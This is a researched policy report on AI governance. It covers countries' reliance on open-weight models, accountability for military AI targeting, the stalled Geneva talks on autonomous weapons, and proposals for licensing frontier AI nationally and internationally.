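Most countries have no developer that could build a top-tier model, yet they could lose a great deal if the United States or China adopted such a tier. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside those two countries. Fifty of the projects concern language models, and 40 of those disclose how the models are built. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train one from scratch and four do both. More than half of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that someone else published. Singapore's national programme, for instance, has built a model on Qwen.

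Published weights appeal to small countries partly because of their price, but also because they offer control, since no foreign company can switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded. Regulators worry about published weights because nobody can recall them, which is a large part of their value to a small country.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered what Beijing's October draft might mean for such countries in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026). It saw the draft as a sign that China might move away from its long support for openness. If Beijing did stop open releases, the models that governments already have would keep working, but those governments would miss the new abilities and repairs in the next version and fall further behind each year. Sharma thinks this need to return to the supplier is the main source of power over them,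 more than any hidden back door in the files.

The dependence is still fairly shallow. Sharma points out that a ministry able to retrain its system on an American model within a few months can change suppliers, and that the developers of Southeast Asia's leading regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese bases. Changing suppliers would become harder if a country's software, trained engineers and chips all came to depend on one family of models. It can also be expensive. When the United States began removing Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished after six years.

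Europe has a similar problem. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the leading closed models are American, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen dominate the use of open ones. It warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace Europe's dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

Such countries have reason to resist a strict tier or to switch to whichever supplier keeps publishing its models. A second article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow Chinese progress and would push the world towards Chinese models. In July 2026 China and other Asia-Pacific economies jointly called for developing open-source models "with strong security safeguards", according to MLex's *APEC economies issue AI-cooperation statement at China forum* (2026). That wording would allow a tiered rule but does not require one.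 A country that wants others to accept limits could offer their governments vetted downloads of the restricted models. Hosted access would be safer, but it would make those governments dependent on a foreign company again.

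## What would hold armed forces to account for their use of AI?

Rules about releasing models mostly bind companies and do little to settle who is accountable when an army uses a model and kills the wrong people. In the early days of the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military facility. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign. NOTUS does not report that an AI system selected the school, but if one had, it might have been very hard to say who was at fault.

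Suppose a program compares satellite images with a database and mistakenly recommends a school as a target. An operator with 40 recommendations to check in an hour relies on the program and approves this one after 90 seconds. The commander, who authorised the operation that morning, relies on the operator and never sees the building. After the strike kills people at the school, the developer blames the army's old data, and the army replies that the program passed its tests. All of them may be telling the truth, and the worry that nobody would then answer for the deaths is known as the accountability gap.

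### The law that already applies

The laws of war apply whatever software an army uses. An attacker may aim only at military targets and must do everything feasible to verify that they are military. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes compensation for violations, and it can't escape that responsibility by blaming a program it chose to use. But victims have to show a violation, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. They also need a court that will hear them, and American law bars most suits against the government over combat or injuries suffered abroad.

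It is harder still to hold a particular person or company responsible:

| Who | What a case usually requires | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Intent to attack civilians, or in some courts recklessness | The operator believed the recommendation |
| Commander | The commander knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them | The operator committed no crime, and a program is not a subordinate |
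| Developer | A defective product or negligence | US law protects many contractors who build to the government's specifications |

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether a new weapon would break international law before anyone uses it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews. No outside body checks these reviews, and states rarely publish them. A model that changes with further training may need another review, and lawyers can argue over whether a program that only recommends targets is a weapon.

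Some people see no gap in accountability. A US defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. On this view, an officer who uses a weapon without understanding what it will do is reckless, and existing law can deal with reckless officers. But Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that modern AI can obscure accountability because people often cannot tell how a system reached its decision. That also makes it hard to say what the officer should have foreseen.

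The accountability gap partly predates AI. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that the crew had not meant to hit a hospital. When AI is involved, more people contribute to such a mistake and it is harder to reconstruct. The state's responsibility seems clear enough in principle, but much of what is missing is evidence and someone outside the military who can use it.

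### Exemptions in civilian AI law

Civilian AI law mostly does not cover military use. The EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even when the supplier or user is a private contractor. If an army later lends its targeting software to the police, the Act applies to the police use. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to hospitals and armies must still meet the civilian duties for that model, but the Act does not govern what the army does with it.

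The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty open to countries outside Europe, does not cover national defence. The council's founding statute had already excluded defence from its powers. States need not apply the convention to their national security activities, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

These exemptions exist because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Still, it is odd that a European regulator may eventually be able to fine a company over a program that sorts job applications, but has no power under the Act over one that sorts bombing targets. Armies' own rules therefore matter a great deal.

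### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known of these is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack targets that an operator has selected. Their design must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, and the people who use them must follow the law of war.

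Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Supervised defences against incoming attacks, such as a ship's anti-missile guns, are exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

Even military leaders have misunderstood the directive. In 2021 a US colonel working on defences against drones said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 revision did not add such a requirement. It was nine pages longer and included ethical principles and a flowchart for officials, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Yet the official who spoke to NOTUS cited the directive to support the claim that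 a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive is also mainly about weapons, so it does not cover a chatbot that suggests targets to a planner. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead base oversight on a system's behaviour, with closer scrutiny if it depends on machine learning that brings AI-specific risks and helps to decide or advise on lethal force, whether or not a person approves the result. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly proposes treating the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House draft of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force. Any of these proposals would cover the program in the school example, which the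 current directive probably would not.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would prevent a hurried rewrite from endangering American troops and allies. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as an official, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was meanwhile setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

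### Judgment or control?

Many campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, want to replace the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "meaningful human control".

A drone might be sent to search ten square kilometres for tanks and attack any it finds during the next six hours. The American standard might allow this with nobody watching, because a commander could exercise judgment beforehand by checking the intelligence, choosing an area without civilian traffic and limiting the time. Under a strict version of meaningful human control, someone would have to see each target and be able to call off the attack, so the drone would have to hold its fire whenever the enemy jammed its radio. A looser version might accept the commander's limits on area, time and target, and would not differ much from the American standard.

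Both phrases therefore need more detail before anyone can enforce them. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to supply some in its draft of the defence bill. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft keeps the word "appropriate" but adds that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. The draft otherwise largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

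A person who formally has control may not exercise it. In 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputed this account of how it used the system. If the report is right, the officers could have refused any target but had very little time to find a reason to. A useful standard would have to cover the operator's workload and what the operator can see, as well as who approves the strike.

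### Records, tests and independent review

Anyone investigating the school strike would need to know which version of the program was running, what data it had, what it displayed, how long the operator looked and who approved the attack. The Senate draft would require records of the data and "logic" behind target selection. The data are fairly easy to keep, but the logic is harder to record because a neural network's calculations don't include reasons a person can read, and a chatbot's explanation of its own answer may not describe what produced it. Investigators might learn more by running the same version again with one fact changed, such as the date of the satellite image.

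The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would show whether a mistake was a one-off or had happened many times before, which matters when deciding what a commander should have known. But soldiers may report fewer near misses if prosecutors can read the reports, so the Pentagon might have to protect honest reports while still punishing people who conceal incidents.

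Accuracy tests could prevent some deaths, but a single percentage can mislead. The Future of Life Institute has proposed a standard of 99.999%. If a program that accurate classified a million vehicles, 100 of them military, it would find nearly all the military vehicles and wrongly flag about ten civilian ones, so about one in 11 of its recommended targets would be civilian. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 civilian vehicles, ten times the number of military ones. A test therefore has to measure errors among the targets a program recommends, under conditions like those in which the army will use it.

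Those conditions can change quickly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe. It may perform badly in the tropics, especially if engineers have repeatedly adjusted it to do well in the European tests. Its users may not notice, because they can't easily see how it reaches its decisions. This is a good reason to retest a system when it moves to a new region or its developer updates it. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) includes such oversight throughout a system's life among the ways to preserve accountability.

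The Senate draft assigns the testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which is separate from the offices that buy weapons. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Outsiders can check very little. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to comment on whether particular weapons had gone through the directive's review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to concerns that included accountability. A reviewer inside the department can catch technical faults, but is in a weak position to investigate the senior officials who approved the system.

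Congress could do more, and the Senate version of the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the final bill on 8 December, but its announcement does not mention the AI provisions. If the provisions become law, they will be harder to remove than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Most of these duties would still apply before or during an attack. A victim's family would get better evidence but no new right to compensation.

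### Conditions in contracts

An army that buys its AI from companies also signs contracts, and either side can put conditions in them. Anthropic tried to do so as the seller. It had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, gives the sequence that followed:

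- **24 February:** Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the new term by 27 February.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon's term, "any lawful use", can reasonably be defended on the grounds that elected legislators and courts decide what is lawful, and an unelected company should not add its own rules to a military operation. However, the term is a weak limit where the law is vague, as it is on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limits had a similar weakness. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, connects the dispute to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. It was unclear, for example, whether Anthropic's terms allowed a planner to use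 Claude to rank targets for human approval.

Two courts have since reached different results on related measures. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but may not punish the company by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by telling contractors not to do unrelated business with it.

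On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a separate procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in late November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December, so the exclusion stands for now.

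The order that set the deadline for Directive 3000.09 also applies the Pentagon's position more widely. It directs agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). This leaves American companies that want military business little room to set their own conditions.

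As the buyer, the Pentagon could still require suppliers to keep old versions of a model, report known faults and let government testers examine each update. These terms would probably do more for accountability than a ban on a loosely defined use, because an investigator could check whether the supplier had met them. But only the Pentagon could enforce them, and it might not want to if an investigation was likely to embarrass it.

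### Open models in military hands

A developer that releases a model's weights openly may have no contract to negotiate with the armed forces that use it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Meta's Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta called any such use unauthorised and contrary to its terms. A few days later it opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, and Scale AI announced a version called Defense Llama. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list both tools as demonstrated rather than deployed. Nobody outside the Chinese military seems to know whether ChatBIT ever influenced an operation.

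Meta's original ban may therefore have restrained American forces more than Chinese forces, because American forces had reason to respect an American company's terms. The ban also gave Meta no way to find out how armed forces used its model. A company that hosts a closed model may at least have logs, though perhaps not if the model runs on a classified network.

This makes the army's own records more important. Open weights could help in one respect, because an investigator can keep an exact copy of the model and run it again years later, whereas the supplier of a hosted model may have changed or retired it. The army would also have to save the inputs and settings and let the investigator see them, which a government that wants to hide a mistake would presumably refuse to do.

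### The military's objections

Military officials have practical reasons to resist many of these rules. The most obvious is speed, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile. The 2023 directive already makes allowances for supervised defences against such attacks. Speed matters less against a fixed target such as a building. Computers can also keep records almost instantly, so the need for speed is a better argument against compulsory human approval than against logs.

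People also make terrible mistakes. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, although the essay's title refers to a human error. If a tested system killed fewer civilians than tired soldiers would, a rule that always put a soldier in charge could lead to more civilian deaths. Nobody can tell whether a system is safer without comparing its record with that of soldiers, which is another reason to keep records of both.

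The secrecy objection is stronger where records would reveal sources or show an enemy how to fool a sensor. Investigators with security clearances could still read those records, and the Pentagon could publish incident totals without describing each system. Withholding the records from everyone outside the department that carried out the strike would be harder to justify.

Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing, and that new technology can make a rule outdated within six months. An army that waits for approval could lose a drone battle to an enemy that doesn't. Gallego replies that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill, and therefore to go to war. Rounds's objection is also weaker against testing and records than against limits on autonomy, because an army gains little in battle from not knowing how often its weapons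 fail.

Horowitz suggests that armies have their own reasons to want weapons that work, since a system that mistakes one vehicle for another may attack its own side. They have much less reason to investigate harm to foreign civilians, who cannot vote and usually cannot sue. Defence ministries may improve testing themselves, but an inquiry into a bombed school will probably need a legislature or a court that can demand the records.

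## Why is there no binding treaty on autonomous weapons?

An inquiry ordered by one country's legislature covers only that country's army, so rules for every army need an agreement between states. Governments have been discussing one on autonomous weapons since 2013. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Most wanted to start negotiations or were open to it, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the meeting's rules let any one country block a decision.

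### A convention that needs everyone's agreement

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, are in five protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Campaigners want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

Members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. A reasonable argument for this is that a rule Russia, China and the United States all accepted would matter more on a battlefield than one written by countries with few such weapons. But consensus also applies to procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an annual meeting at which Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if observers faced new restrictions, so the states met informally. The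 next year's meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives the early history. States agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, held three of them, and in 2016 set up a formal group of governmental experts. A United Nations (2022) report and a United Nations (2025) one record the group's later instructions, which have changed slowly:

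| Year | What states asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

In diplomacy, an "instrument" is an agreed document that may or may not be binding. The 2023 instructions added that the experts should not prejudge whether this one would be binding.

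### Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, would ban some weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and let armies use the others under conditions. It would not cover a program that recommends a school as a target to a human operator. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warned that states may be missing a chance to connect the weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI.

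By August 2026 the draft prohibited the use of any system whose effects an army could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It required human judgment and control in the use of all other systems, with specific measures to put them into practice. Armies would have to test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions, and the weapons would have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

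The prohibition adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thought the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted a treaty to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions.

One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and it expects police forces and armed groups to acquire such weapons once armies have them. An army that faces infantry attacks every day would give up a lot by accepting this ban.

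The other rule would let autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's example of a target this would rule out is a civilian bus that has carried soldiers. Suppose an army programs a drone to attack that bus, but the bus is carrying schoolchildren again when the drone finds it. Under existing law, investigators would have to ask what the commander knew and whether the precautions were adequate. Under the ICRC's rule, programming the drone to target a bus would itself be the violation, and the drone's target list would prove it. Earlier drafts contained this rule, but negotiators had removed it by August.

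The text lost more content in the experts' final week. They adopted their report on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Russia and the United States did not block the report, which contained no commitments for them. According to the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The group's Dutch chair called the result "monumental" and said that it still covered human control, reducing risks, and accountability.

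### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what to do with this text. Support for negotiations had been growing. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025, and by August 2026 it counted more than 70, including 66 members of the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the middle of the conference, slightly overstates that support, since the legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

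Fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had already asked for a strict mandate. Under their plan, experts would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol that year, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The 25 days are nearly as many as the previous group had in three years.

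The opponents gave different reasons:

- **Russia** argued at the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.
- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms and would largely leave controls to individual states.
- **Israel** also opposed a timetable for a binding agreement.

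Britain did not join the 50 states and asked for a way forward with "broad support". China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which did not commit it to either side.

Russia began the week by blocking the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of the closed negotiations that followed, for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters then gave up one part after another:

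- **Friday afternoon:** states would negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.
- **Later that night:** the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2 a.m. on Saturday:** they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **By 3:30 a.m.:** they would "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

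Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations. The United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week, but Løvold attributes the final deletions to Russia.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed this outcome as "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

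The instruction to "elaborate, by consensus" dates from 2021, and five years of work under it and its successor produced no binding obligation. The Swiss can fairly point out that the experts must now draft an agreement, and no longer just elements of one, but either Russia or the United States can still veto the draft, a recommendation to make it binding, or its adoption in 2028. Campaigners therefore have good reason to seek a treaty elsewhere.

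### Could willing states write their own treaty?

Supporters of a landmine ban faced the same problem in 1996, when members of the convention tightened its rules on mines but would not prohibit them. Canada invited any willing government to negotiate separately, and 122 states signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. Norway led a similar process that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty.

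Løvold thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons will have to take this route. No government appears to have started such a process by early December 2026. It would need a country willing to host and pay for the talks, and enough others willing to give up hope of including Russia. The 50 states that wanted a mandate have not promised to do that. A state risks little by supporting negotiations that Russia can block, but a separate treaty might bind a country like Germany without binding Russia.

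States can also avoid the veto by going to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly can also start negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

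The Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft of the latest resolution, lists 21 sponsors, and 156 states voted for the resolution. It sent the issue back to the convention, though "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly does not appear to have ordered negotiations of its own since the Geneva conference. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) explains Russia's vote against the 2024 resolution by calling its goal "unacceptable".

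The arms trade case suggests that the next two years could be useful even if Russia never changes its mind. If the experts produce a good draft by 2028 and a country vetoes it, the majority could take that draft to the Assembly. This would work only if they resisted weakening the text to win Russian consent, which is what they did in November.

### Declarations without legal force

Governments can also sign non-binding declarations promising to use military AI responsibly. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises the idea that states must choose between a binding treaty and nothing. Declarations are quicker to write, can cover target-recommendation software as well as weapons, and need no ratification, but a government can ignore one without breaking the law.

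The United States issued its own declaration in 2023, asking states to test their military AI, train its users and be able to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

Support for the other main effort, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has fallen. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, China endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023 but not the second's, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) attributes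 this reluctance to countries' fear of helping their enemies.

The United States argues in Geneva for voluntary norms instead of a treaty, but its failure to sign the most recent set of voluntary norms weakens that argument.

### Is a treaty worth much without the main military powers?

Sceptics argue that a treaty would restrain only armies that follow rules anyway. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, finds that the great powers resist regulation to protect their military advantage and status, and calls Ukraine and Gaza testing grounds for these weapons. If the states that make and use most of them stay out, a treaty could leave its members worse armed without protecting anybody.

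Campaigners reply that treaties also influence states that never join. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as treaties that work. The landmine ban is the most useful test because the largest military powers never joined it. The United States is one of them, yet apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan it has not used anti-personnel mines since 1991. Many manufacturers stopped making them, and a company that sells to dozens of treaty members has a reason to follow their rules.

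However, Russia also stayed out of the treaty and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. The United States began sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty. The norm held for a long time among states that felt safe, but it has been failing where a treaty member faces an enemy that ignores it.

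Autonomous weapons are probably harder to ban than anti-personnel mines. Most armies could manage without mines, but a drone that keeps attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio is very useful. Violations would also be harder to prove, because a mine is easy to identify, while the same drone can be remotely controlled on one flight and autonomous on the next, depending on its software. Uppsala University (2026) argues from the history of arms control that verification depends on mutual trust, and there is little of that now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

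Russia's conduct is some evidence for the campaigners' view. A new protocol would not have bound Russia without its consent, so its diplomats could have let other countries negotiate one and then declined to join. Instead, they spent a week preventing those negotiations, which suggests they expected even a treaty without Russia to cause them some trouble.

A treaty among willing states would still be worth having, mainly for its effect on their own armies and arms exports. If France, Germany and Italy joined, it would cover several large arms industries. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people might be the best place to start, because its scope is clear and it covers the use that worries campaigners most. But recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that Russia's neighbours would be the hardest states to recruit, and such a treaty could not be expected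 to restrain Russia in its present war.

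## How would an international licence work?

Most plans for licensing advanced AI try to avoid the single-country veto that stalled the weapons talks in Geneva. National regulators would issue the licences, and participating countries would use trade to put pressure on those that stayed out.

### What could a licence cover?

A short American policy memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, sets out a basic design with oversight of hardware, training and deployment. The memo is unsigned and undated, but it cites research from April 2023 and describes the first LLaMA as Meta's latest powerful model, so it was probably written before Llama 2 came out that July. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, proposed oversight of the same three stages in August 2023, according to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023), but this similarity does not show who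 wrote the memo.

Under the memo's scheme, anyone who acquired a large stock of AI chips would need a licence, and would have to keep the chips secure and report large training runs. A developer would need a second licence before starting such a run, and to get it would have to use methods that make the model less likely to design weapons, reveal nuclear secrets or escape like a computer worm. A third licence, for release, would depend on an independent evaluation of the finished model. Its terms would be lighter for hosted models, which a company can correct later, than for published weights.

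The earlier licences help officials enforce the later ones. Anyone can upload a file anonymously, so officials need to know which powerful models exist before someone releases them. They therefore have to monitor large training runs, which they can find only if they know who holds the chips.

The memo's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. It suggested requiring a licence for training above 10^27 "bit operations", a unit that later proposals don't use. If an operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit operations, the threshold is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations. The memo's threshold was about three times higher, so only the next generation of models would have crossed it.

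Epoch AI has since estimated that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, or eight times the memo's threshold. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030. If training compute grew steadily from GPT-4 to that figure, the largest runs of 2026 would use roughly 1 to 3 × 10^27 operations, though developers rarely publish the real numbers.

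The memo's other thresholds are also outdated. It suggested licensing stocks of more than 1,000 chips, which few companies had in 2023. Leading developers now use hundreds of thousands. It also suggested reviewing the release of any model with more than 100 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has over 20 times that many. The memo does say officials would have to keep changing the thresholds.

A complete version of this scheme would need new legislation in the United States. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, tested an almost identical scheme against the government's existing powers. They found that several of those powers could support parts of the scheme, but not all of it. Export rules were among the most promising, but they generally exempt software that is already freely available to the public. A release licence for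 open weights would have to remove or work around that exemption.

### Are the tests good enough?

A regulator also needs tests reliable enough to justify granting or refusing a licence. The memo concedes that existing techniques are "insufficient in scale or scope", and calls for government experts on biological, nuclear and cyber weapons to help improve them.

Weak tests are a much bigger problem for the release licence than for the other two. An inspector can check whether a data centre has proper security, or whether its owner reported a training run, without knowing what the model can do. A government could therefore start licensing chips and large training runs while its testers were still learning.

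Suppose reviewers catch eight of every ten dangerous models and approve the other two. The regulator can suspend those two later if they are hosted, but not if their weights are public. This is a good argument for the memo's lighter terms for hosted access. It also suggests that a developer should get a licence for hosted access first, and apply to publish the weights after outsiders have had a few months to look for problems.

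The memo would require a licence only the first time someone publishes a model's weights, with no further review of modified versions. Officials could in theory license each of those too, but individuals can make them cheaply and upload them anonymously, so the memo calls such a rule unenforceable in practice.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The memo is a plan for the United States, and a company could try to escape it by moving abroad. Trager and colleagues designed jurisdictional certification to deal with that. It would work in five steps:

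1. Participating states agree on minimum standards for the most capable civilian models. A new International AI Organization maintains the standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organization audits the state, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them. If the state passes, the organization certifies it.
4. Certified states refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified state went into making them. They can also refuse to export AI chips to that state.
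5. In the stricter version, a state has to adopt these trade restrictions to keep its own certification.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. A country that punishes a rule-breaker usually loses some trade and goodwill, so each country hopes that another will act. If a country would lose its certification for failing to punish a rule-breaker, it has a reason to act anyway. However, this version would be harder to launch, because governments would have to commit to future trade disputes. It could also break down if one very large market left.

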